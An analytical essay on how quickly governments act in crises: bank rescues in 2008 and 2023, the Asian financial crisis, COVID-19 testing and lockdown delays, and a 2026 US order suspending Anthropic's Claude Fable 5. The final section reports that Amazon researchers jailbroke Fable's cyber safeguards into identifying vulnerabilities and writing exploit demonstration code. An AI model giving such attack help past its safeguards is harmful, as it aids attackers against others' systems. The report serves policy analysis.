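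The comparison with 2008 is imperfect because guaranteeing the deposits of two banks is a much smaller decision than spending $700 billion, and the officials of 2023 had seen what happened after Lehman. But officials had also used the exception quickly in 2008. Over the weekend before the House vote, the two boards and the Treasury approved it for Wachovia, a large bank whose depositors were leaving, so that Citigroup could buy it with the FDIC's help. They finished early on Monday 29 September, hours before the House rejected the rescue bill. Wells Fargo later bought Wachovia without that help. Even in the same crisis and under the same administration, officials using the statute acted faster than Congress, although on a smaller question.

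It is less clear how much of a check the approvals were in 2023. A unanimous vote can mean that the case was obvious, or that officials who work closely together saw the danger in the same way. In Tsebelis's terms, most of the nine may have been absorbed, meaning that their approval added no further constraint. Quartz noted that the government had not treated either bank as systemically important before that weekend, so officials had to make that judgement during the run. Nobody can know whether depositors would have fled other banks without the guarantee. Even with it, First Republic failed seven weeks later.

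### What Congress gave and took away in 2010

By 2023, the US government no longer had some of the emergency powers it had in 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, expanded the government's power to close failing companies and limited its power to keep them open.

| Power | In 2008 | After 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a failing financial company that is not a bank | No suitable procedure for Lehman | The FDIC can wind it up if two boards recommend it and the Treasury Secretary decides |
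| Emergency loans from the Federal Reserve | Could go to a single company, such as AIG | Only through programs open to many borrowers, with the Treasury Secretary's approval |
| FDIC help under the systemic risk exception | Could go to a bank that was still open | Only after the bank has failed and the FDIC has taken it over |
| FDIC guarantees of debt across the banking system | Approved under the same exception | Congress must approve |

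Officials said they had let Lehman fail because they had no legal power to rescue it, which some scholars dispute, and no orderly way to close it. The first row of the table shows the response to that complaint, and the other rows show responses to public anger about AIG and the banks. Many members of Congress thought rescues rewarded reckless companies and encouraged others to take the same risks. They also objected that unelected officials had committed enormous sums without a vote.

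Under the new procedure for winding up companies, the Treasury Secretary must ask a federal court to approve a takeover if the company objects. The court can block an unlawful takeover, but if it doesn't rule within 24 hours, the takeover goes ahead.

Under these changes, officials in 2023 could use the exception to protect Silicon Valley Bank's depositors after the bank had failed, but not to keep it open. For other banks, the Federal Reserve created a lending program backed by up to $25 billion of Treasury money. Any federally insured bank could use it, which met the new requirement that emergency lending be open to many borrowers.

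Narrower powers could slow the government's response to the next crisis. If depositors had started to leave hundreds of banks at once in 2023, the government might have wanted to guarantee deposits everywhere, which would have required Congress's approval. Congress chose this delay deliberately because it wanted to approve any guarantee of that size. How much harm this does depends on whether a future House would reject the first bill, as it did in 2008. Any bill creating similar standing powers for AI would first have to pass the same House and Senate.

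### Too few veto players

*Institutions and Investors* (MacIntyre, 2001) compares four countries in the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 that had fairly similar economies but very different numbers of veto players in government. It found a different pattern from the one the events of 2008 might suggest, that a government with fewer veto players would manage a crisis better.

| Country | Veto players | Policy in the crisis | Loss of investment |
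|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | At least six coalition parties | Stuck | Severe |
| Philippines | President, House and Senate | Slow but fairly steady | Mildest of the four |
| Malaysia | Leadership of the ruling party | Repeated reversals | Severe |
| Indonesia | President Suharto | Extreme reversals | Worst of the four |

In March 1997, Thailand's finance minister announced that the ten weakest finance companies had to raise new capital within sixty days. Senior members of the government had interests in some of them and blocked the plan, and the central bank had to keep the companies from failing. By late July the government had suspended sixteen finance companies, and the central bank's emergency loans to them had reached about 10 percent of the country's annual output. Each coalition party could threaten to bring down the government, so the prime minister kept compromising.

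Indonesia's President Suharto had nobody to persuade, which at first seemed to help. His government postponed expensive building projects, raised interest rates and quickly reached an agreement with the International Monetary Fund. Then he signed a decree reviving fifteen projects that the government had postponed or put under review. The government closed sixteen banks, including one owned by his son, who soon announced that he had taken over another. The central bank tightened the money supply, then put large amounts of money into the banking system. The economy shrank by 13 percent in 1998.

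Malaysia had a milder version of this when the prime minister and his finance minister pursued conflicting policies. One businessman complained, "There's a lot of risk that's not quantifiable because of the flip-flops."

MacIntyre concluded that the risk to investors is highest when a government has either too many veto players to change a bad policy or too few for anyone to rely on a good one. A measure that depends on people's confidence, such as a bank guarantee, works only if they expect the government to keep its promise. Requiring a second approval can therefore make a decision more effective as well as slower, because the decision becomes harder to reverse.

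MacIntyre acknowledged that four countries are too few to prove this. The Philippines had built up less short-term foreign debt than Thailand and might have suffered less under any government. Malaysia and Indonesia both had a single veto player, so the number of veto players alone can't explain why Indonesia did so much worse. He also expected the theory to be most useful for developing countries, because courts and independent central banks restrain most rich democracies' governments even when one party controls the legislature.

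The Philippines made some decisions without going through all three of its veto players. President Fidel Ramos could order every department to cut its non-staff spending by a quarter without asking Congress, and the central bank could tighten the rules for lenders under powers the legislature had already given it. Income tax reform needed Congress and did not pass until December 1997, months after the currency fell. Because the government already had consent for the urgent measures, it could take longer to argue about the tax.

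## Virus tests and lockdowns in early 2020

The officials who guaranteed Silicon Valley Bank's deposits knew they had until Monday morning. An epidemic has no such deadline, and each day of waiting leaves more people infected. COVID-19 appeared in China in December 2019. Early the next year, the United States needed a test for the virus, and Britain had to decide whether to order people to stay at home. American officials lost weeks to a faulty test kit while a rule limited who could provide a replacement. British ministers already had the legal power they needed, and most of their delay came before they accepted how serious the threat was.

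### What a day of delay costs

If the number of infections doubles every d days, a delay of t days multiplies it by

2^(t/d).

Suppose 1,000 people have the virus and the number doubles every three days. A government that waits six days will face 4,000 infections, and one that waits two weeks will face about 25,000. The table gives the multiplier for other scenarios.

| Doubling time | 1 day's delay | 7 days' delay | 14 days' delay |
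|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.26 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 5 days | 1.15 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| 7 days | 1.10 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

A day's delay increases infections by the same percentage however many people are infected when it happens, as long as every later step also happens a day later. If cases double every three days and a form sits on a desk for a day when there are ten cases, there will be 26 percent more infections when the final measure starts. A day lost when there are ten thousand cases has the same effect. Officials are unlikely to feel this, because a day seems to matter little when hardly anyone is ill.

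The formula holds only while growth is exponential. Growth slows when people start to avoid one another, whether or not a government has told them to.

### The official test

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually makes the first test for a new disease, because it is often the first to obtain samples. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether laboratories may use the test. Both agencies belong to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose inspector general reviewed what each did. The secretary of health declared the emergency on January 31, so the day of the month in each February date in the table is also the number of days since the declaration.

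| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 January | The secretary declares a public health emergency |
| 4 February | The secretary declares that emergency authorization of tests is justified, and the FDA authorizes the CDC's test |
| 6 February | The CDC starts sending kits to public health laboratories |
| 10 February | The CDC tells the FDA that ten laboratories have problems with one component |
| 12 February | The number reaches 26 |
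| 21 February | The FDA learns that only seven public health laboratories are using the test |
| 24 February | The laboratories' association asks the FDA to let some of them use their own tests |
| 26 February | The FDA lets laboratories leave out the faulty component |
| 28 February | The CDC distributes new kits |
| 29 February | The FDA lets qualified laboratories use their own tests before it has reviewed them |

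The FDA authorized the CDC's test one day after receiving the complete application. The trouble began earlier, in the laboratory that designed the kit. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), it was a research laboratory with two or three scientists and no procedures for manufacturing a test. The laboratory's lead scientist asked for about 20 more people on 15 January and got about 13, some of them part-time. The scientist also had to write the procedures while making the kit, starting from those of the CDC's influenza laboratory.

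Unlike Allison's organizations, which went wrong by following routines that did not fit, this laboratory had no routine to follow, and another abandoned one that did fit. The CDC had no samples of the virus, so it needed artificial viral material to check that the test worked. Outside manufacturers said they could not help for at least two weeks, so the CDC asked its own facility to make the material while the facility was also making the chemicals for the test. The facility normally kept these jobs apart because a trace of viral material in the chemicals can make a test come out positive when there is no virus. Staff used separate machines and rooms to reduce the risk.

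The CDC concluded in 2021 that contamination during manufacturing had caused some false positives and that a design flaw may have caused others. The inspector general's auditors were told that contamination at this facility could not be ruled out. If the contamination happened there, the CDC avoided a wait of about two weeks but then took 22 days, from 6 to 28 February, to get working kits to the laboratories.

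The CDC sent out the test kits before it had finished quality control, which might have caught the fault. Staff were using two incompatible document systems and about four versions of the quality-control procedure.

The terms of the authorization made the fault slower to work around once laboratories had reported it. The first component to fail, called N3, was meant to detect related viruses in case the new one mutated. Laboratories could have tested for the virus without N3, but the authorization required them to use the test as labeled. The CDC began considering changes on 15 February, and the FDA agreed to drop N3 on the 26th, after the CDC sent data showing that dropping it would not affect the results. Some of those eleven days went to gathering evidence the FDA needed, though the reviews do not give the number.

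The FDA also did not know how bad the shortage was. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2022) explains in *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* that the agency talks to the developer of an authorized test, not to the laboratories using it. The FDA assumed that dozens of public laboratories were testing, until press reports suggested otherwise. When it asked the CDC on 21 February, the CDC said that seven were testing but assured it that these sites and the CDC's own laboratory were meeting the country's needs. The FDA did not join the regular calls between the CDC and the laboratories' association until after the association wrote on 24 February.

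### The approval that an emergency added

Hospitals and universities often make tests for use in their own laboratories. The FDA has long claimed the power to review these laboratory-developed tests, but in ordinary times it has mostly chosen not to use it. During a declared emergency, however, it expected these tests to have an emergency use authorization. To get one, a developer must show that it is reasonable to believe the test may be effective, a lower standard than for full approval.

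The emergency procedure is a shortcut for companies selling test kits but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HHS Announcement on FDA Premarket Review of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2020), it was an additional requirement for hospitals making their own tests.

| Maker of the test | Ordinary times | After the declaration of 4 February | After 29 February |
|---|---|---|---|
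| Company selling kits | Full FDA review | Emergency authorization | Emergency authorization (relaxed on 16 March) |
| Qualified laboratory, for its own use | Usually no FDA review | Emergency authorization | Use after checking the test and notifying the FDA, with an application due in 15 business days |

A university laboratory that might have tested patients in January without asking the FDA therefore needed its permission in February. Two FDA officials, Shuren and Stenzel (2020), write in *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* that a laboratory's emergency application was about 40 pages, compared with about 1,000 for full approval. But for a laboratory that normally filed nothing, all 40 pages would have been extra work. Until February the FDA also required applications on paper, which many first-time applicants found a burden.

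The FDA had a reason to be stricter about tests in an emergency. A poor test for a familiar disease mostly harms the patients who take it, and their doctors have other evidence to go on. Early in an epidemic, a false negative may also send an infected person back to work, and false results can mislead officials deciding what to close and whom to isolate.

Events after the FDA lifted the rule support this reasoning. In the first week, seven laboratories notified the FDA that they would start testing. One later withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had problems with how they designed or checked theirs. A later FDA analysis of 125 laboratory-developed tests found such problems in 82.

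The results were worse for antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the disease. On 16 March the FDA allowed companies to sell them without any review, and by the end of April 164 were on the market. Some companies falsely claimed that their tests could diagnose a current infection. The FDA reversed the policy on 4 May and eventually took more than 260 tests off its list of permitted tests, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), a review by Congress's auditor.

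These figures count faulty tests, and nobody knows how many patients received a wrong result. They also compare unreviewed tests with good ones, but in mid-February the alternative for most public laboratories was to send samples to the CDC. Review did not guarantee a good test either, since the FDA had authorized only one test, and that test failed.

### How much time the rule cost

In FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19*, lawyers who worked with test companies wrote that the lack of testing at the outset could be "directly linked" to the FDA's policy on laboratory-developed tests. The FDA told GAO that until the end of February only the CDC had sent it data from clinical samples, so it had no other finished application to delay.

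Both accounts are incomplete. Most developers had little access to samples until the middle or end of March, which would have slowed them with or without the rule. But the number of applications is a poor measure of how many laboratories wanted to test. Letters to the FDA in late February showed that many did not know they were allowed to apply, and one developer told the inspector general that the obstacles before 29 February were too high for it to apply. Applications that laboratories never made are hard to find in the records, like the flights the CIA stopped requesting in 1962.

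The quick response to the new policy suggests that some laboratories had been nearly ready. Seven notified the FDA in the first week, 65 had done so by late March, and 245 by 11 May. However, on 29 February, the day it introduced the policy, the FDA also reduced the number of patient samples a developer needed and accepted more artificial ones, made by adding viral material to human specimens. The notifications are therefore not enough to tell which change mattered more.

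The rule could have delayed testing by at most 25 days, from 4 to 29 February. If infections were doubling every five days, they would have multiplied by 32 in that time. Not all of that growth can be attributed to the rule, because a test reduces infections only if people act on the result. But officials could not isolate cases they had not found. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Early Development and Regulation of Diagnostic Testing for COVID-19*, the FDA changed its policy just as the first cases of community spread were being confirmed. Community spread means infections with no known link to travel or to another patient, so finding it depends on testing people who have neither link.

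It was also unclear whether the FDA could impose the rule in the way it did. *Deadly Delay*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, calls the FDA's authority over these laboratories in an emergency "asserted". In August 2020 HHS, the FDA's parent department, announced that the FDA would not require review of laboratory-developed tests without first going through formal rulemaking, which includes publishing a proposal and taking comments. The FDA then declined to review such tests at all, and HHS told it to review any that laboratories submitted voluntarily. HHS had settled the question of the FDA's authority, at least for a time, more than six months after the answer was most urgent.

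Ending the waiver took even longer. By September 2021, laboratories and companies could use 370 tests that the FDA had not reviewed. FDA officials told GAO that the waiver's risks had begun to outweigh its benefits, but the agency did not start phasing it out until that November. GAO recommended that the FDA decide in advance when such waivers should begin and end.

The FDA's draft *Enforcement Policy for Certain In Vitro Diagnostic Devices* (2024) proposed letting certain government laboratories, and other laboratories with government agreements, introduce tests before an emergency declaration, which would directly address the problem of February 2020. After the declaration, they could keep testing while they prepared an application, normally within 21 days, and while the FDA reviewed it. Many university and hospital laboratories would not have qualified. The draft was also tied to a wider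 rule on laboratory tests, which the FDA had rescinded by late September 2025, according to Akin Gump's *FDA's Latest on Emergency Diagnostics* (2025).

That month FDA issued *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025) in response to GAO. It lists what officials will weigh before granting a waiver: the need for tests, their benefits and risks, the alternatives, and ways to limit harm from false results. It sets no trigger for a waiver, such as a number of days with only one test available. Officials would start the next emergency with a better list of questions, but they would still have to decide during the emergency whether to grant a waiver.

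### Britain's lost weeks

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, examined how the governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland made their main decisions, and called February 2020 "a lost month". Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, that month, and that work slowed during the school half-term holiday. The inquiry said the health department gave misleading assurances, and many people believed that the country was well prepared for a pandemic.

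| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Ministers do not treat the threat as urgent |
| 13 March | It is clear that there are several times as many cases as previously estimated |
| 16 March | The government advises people to isolate if ill and to keep their distance |
| 23 March | Johnson announces a mandatory lockdown |
| 26 March | The regulations for England take effect |

The inquiry judged that by 13 March it was clear that the existing approach risked overwhelming the health service. Ministers changed course within three days, but at first they only issued advice. They ordered a lockdown a week later, ten days after the evidence had become clear. Weaker evidence had been available for several weeks before 13 March.

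The law caused little of the delay. The Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 already allowed the health secretary to make emergency regulations without waiting for a vote in Parliament. Johnson announced the lockdown before the regulations existed, so for three days the police had no power to enforce it. Preparing the regulations in advance could have removed those three days, but not the delay in February, when the government was slow to interpret the evidence.

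The delay also left ministers with fewer choices. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* argues that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the restrictions of 16 March had come earlier, when there were fewer cases. It rejects the criticism that the four governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, because by then their advisers were warning of deaths on a scale no government could accept. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, said in her statement that the governments "had no choice by then", but that their own acts and omissions had put them in that position.

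### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The inquiry also said that starting the lockdown a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48 percent. If a week's delay roughly doubled the deaths, the formula gives an average doubling time of a little over seven days for that week. The virus would probably have spread faster if nobody had been trying to avoid it. With a doubling time of three and a half days, locking down a week earlier would have prevented three-quarters of the deaths. The inquiry's estimate is therefore consistent with growth that had already slowed, as one would expect after the advice of 16 March.

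*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock and colleagues, 2021) contains a closely matching figure. Knock and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to data on deaths, hospital patients and infections, then simulated an earlier lockdown. Deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400. The earlier lockdown could therefore have saved about 23,000 lives, with a range of about 10,000 to 33,000.

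An estimate like this assumes that people would have obeyed the order as well on 16 March as they did on 23 March, when the news was more frightening. It also stops on 1 July, before the second wave, when some of the people protected by an earlier lockdown might have caught the virus. Delaying those infections would still have had some benefit, because treatment improved and vaccination began that December.

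Some critics think the estimate is far too high. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 percent on average. If an entire lockdown achieves that little, starting one a week earlier cannot halve the deaths. But that average covers many places that locked down at different points in the epidemic, so it is weak evidence about the effect of locking down a week earlier in England, when infections were growing fast.

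In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021), the statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from dates of death to dates of infection and found that fatal infections were probably falling before the lockdown began. If he is right, the advice and people's own caution caused much of the reduction in infections that the model attributes to the order. An earlier order would then have been less valuable, but ministers could also have given the advice earlier. The model's estimate is better evidence that acting a week earlier would have mattered than of how many lives it would have saved.

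### Why some countries acted sooner

Britain and the United States are only two countries, and their delays had different causes. In the spring of 2020, nearly every government faced the same threat within a few weeks, so researchers could compare many of them. They mostly used survival analysis, which estimates how a country's characteristics change the chance that it will act on a given day if it has not already acted.

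*Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2021) examines how quickly European countries closed schools and imposed national lockdowns. Centralized countries acted faster than those that share power with regions. This fits the theory that veto players slow decisions, though centralization is only a rough measure of how many people must agree. Countries with a separate health ministry, or a health minister with medical training, were also faster.

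More surprisingly, countries with more effective governments were slower, as were freer countries and those with more trust between citizens. The researchers suggest that governments that thought highly of their own capacity may have been overconfident. Britain is an example, since according to its inquiry the country believed it was well prepared, but the statistics cannot show what ministers were thinking. An effective government might also wait because it expects to trace cases well enough to avoid a lockdown.

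In *Democracy, State Capacity, and COVID-19 Related School Closures*, Cronert (2020) found the same pattern in a worldwide sample. Other things being equal, countries with more effective governments took longer to close schools. Democracies, however, closed them sooner than authoritarian countries did.

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, by Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), reports that among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, those with stronger democratic institutions were slower to act. This appears to contradict Cronert's result on democracy, but both findings can be true because the samples differ. Nearly all OECD members are democracies, so this study compares stronger democracies with weaker ones, while Cronert's sample includes dictatorships.

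The OECD study was mainly about imitation. Governments tended to adopt a measure after others had done so, and the stronger democracies were more sensitive to what others did. Some of this may not have been imitation, because the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and governments that read the same news could have reached the same conclusion in the same week. To the extent that governments did copy one another, they saved time on interpretation and persuasion, since a minister could point to a neighbor that had already closed its schools. But they also acted no sooner than the neighbor they were watching, even if their own outbreak was further along.

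## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, which it had released to the public three days earlier. Officials had heard about the problem only the evening before, so the decision took about a day. In February 2020, by comparison, the FDA took 25 days to let laboratories use their own virus tests. The government then took 18 days to lift the order on Claude Fable 5, and people still dispute whether the model was dangerous.

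Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic had warned at launch that it could not prevent every jailbreak (a technique for getting past such safeguards).

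A week before the release, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order on powerful AI models. It gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary review of models before their release, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The agencies had not finished by 12 June, and the review would not have covered a model already on the market.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

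| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable's safeguards |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials start asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable, by an official's account |
| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by an Anthropic source's account |
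| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order from the Commerce Department |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organizations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable worldwide |

Most of the times given for Friday come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which cites unnamed people on both sides. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the exact time of the order. Amazon has declined to discuss its conversations with the government, so the count of elapsed time has to start with its calls rather than the day its researchers found the bypass.

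Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, took the warning to White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two men spoke the same day, according to Fortune (2026). Bessent was already leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could threaten banks. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's most advanced models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. The escalation chain was very short, partly because the chief executive of Amazon can get a cabinet secretary on the phone. An independent researcher with the same finding would presumably have waited longer.

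### Two accounts of Friday

Officials say they first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and one told Axios that they spent hours on this early on Friday. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Politico's reconstruction, quotes a senior White House official who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." The official said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but would not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

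A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was. Anthropic's statement says the order gave no specific details either, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the call.

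These accounts are partly compatible. Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow, so he must have known roughly what it was, and by that evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. An official who wanted the model offline within 90 minutes would also have heard a request for more time as a refusal. Hours of pleading early on Friday are harder to reconcile with a first warning at 1 p.m. Perhaps the bypass came up on the early calls but was not described as a national security threat, or most of the pleading took place in the four hours between the ultimatum and the order. Neither side has released a record of the calls.

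Later accounts have made the deadline less clear. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an overview by the law firm Spencer Fane, says that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order itself. Users kept their access for more than four hours after the order arrived, which fits the Axios version better.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. A person close to Anthropic, quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said the company had tested Fable with the government and received its approval. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both statements could be true, in which case the government accepted the risk of a jailbreak on Tuesday but not on Friday.

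### Why one letter was enough

The order was an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell a company that it now needs a license to export a particular item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period an ordinary regulation would need. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter required a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could access either model, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

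Few people had to agree to the order. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* names Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among those on the calls. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). By comparison, at least nine people had to approve the guarantee for Silicon Valley Bank's depositors in 2023.

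Anthropic carried out the order quickly because no other company had to act. People use Fable over the internet, so Anthropic could switch it off for everyone at once. If the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy, no order could have recalled them.

The order's legal basis was much less settled than its speed suggests. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers the letter cited. The first is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, which was the danger Lutnick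 named.

Neither power clearly covers a person who types a question into a website. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points out that BIS had said in three published opinions that remote access to software is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access. The military intelligence regulation also applies to particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person.

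Commerce could reply that access is equivalent to a transfer, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument strained. The export rules exclude compiled software from the kind of release they restrict inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework at least "facially plausible". He considers a theory that the model's answers could be controlled technology if they contained what someone needs to carry out a cyberattack. But that would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

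On 11 September 2001, NORAD's emergency powers saved no time because its officers weren't sure how far they could go. In June 2026 outside lawyers had serious doubts about the government's power, but Lutnick signed the letter anyway and Anthropic obeyed it within hours. A disputed power can work as quickly as a clear one if the official is willing to use it and the recipient doesn't resist. Any court review would have come later, and in this case there was none. Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. It dropped the case after the government restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

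### What the speed cost

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it blocked everyone. Officials may not have minded. If the Anthropic source is right about the 1 p.m. call, they had already asked for a complete shutdown, and an export control was the closest measure they could impose the same day.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that restricting them could bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted the employees two weeks later.

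Allies lost access along with everyone else. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Anthropic already prohibited access from China, so the order mostly shut out Americans and foreigners in countries where the company was allowed to operate.

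The government did not say what would lead to another order. Nearly a week after the shutdown, it had not officially explained this one, Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models fell short of Mythos and posed no such threat, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration first. The letter also changed how OpenAI, which never received it, released its models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next model to a small group of approved partners before anyone else. The executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

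Technical staff from both sides met almost every day after the order. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it blocks harmless requests more often. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), mentions "significant progress" and a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on standards for releasing its models. The letter that lifted the controls four days later added promises to look for security risks and report malicious activity, and reserved the department's right to reimpose the controls.

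How much of the 18 days was avoidable depends on what the government was waiting for. Anthropic could not have started training and testing a classifier before it knew about the technique. But officials could have shortened any negotiation over what the company must promise by publishing standard terms beforehand. Anthropic's account gives no date for when the classifier was ready, so it's impossible to tell how much of the delay came from each. The order also had no expiry date, so officials did not have to justify keeping it in place by any particular day, as with the FDA's waiver for virus tests.

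### Precaution or false alarm

The argument for the order starts from what officials could know on the Thursday night. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Anthropic says that Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. If a jailbreak had opened those abilities to the public, attackers could have collected working tools within hours and kept them after the model was switched off. A shutdown, by contrast, can be reversed. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* therefore calls it the conservative choice to suspend quickly and broadly, and to argue about the technical details afterwards.

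The government may also have had secret intelligence. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave nobody anything new. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, three less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. All eight models it tried could write the demonstration code. If that is right, an adversary could already do everything in Amazon's report without Fable.

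Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the report, told Axios that the researchers asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the order. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

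Some people suspected a motive other than security. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had labeled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another. Those rulings concern the earlier dispute and don't show why Lutnick signed the letter.

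Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples were ordinary, but weaker evidence about the technique, because a demonstration shows only the minimum that a jailbreak can do. Anthropic says that this one exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it describes no attempt to push the technique further. The most useful evidence would come from an independent laboratory that tried the technique against Fable's original safeguards on tasks that weaker models fail, because unlocking those tasks would show that the danger was real.

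Usage records could show whether anyone exploited the bypass between 9 and 12 June. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so these records may have been deleted in July unless the company preserved them. It would also help to know what the government tested before it acted. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, which he said was CAISI's job. If CAISI had examined the bypass by Friday afternoon, officials were not relying on Amazon's account alone. Even if it had not, they may still have been right to act on a credible warning that later proved wrong.

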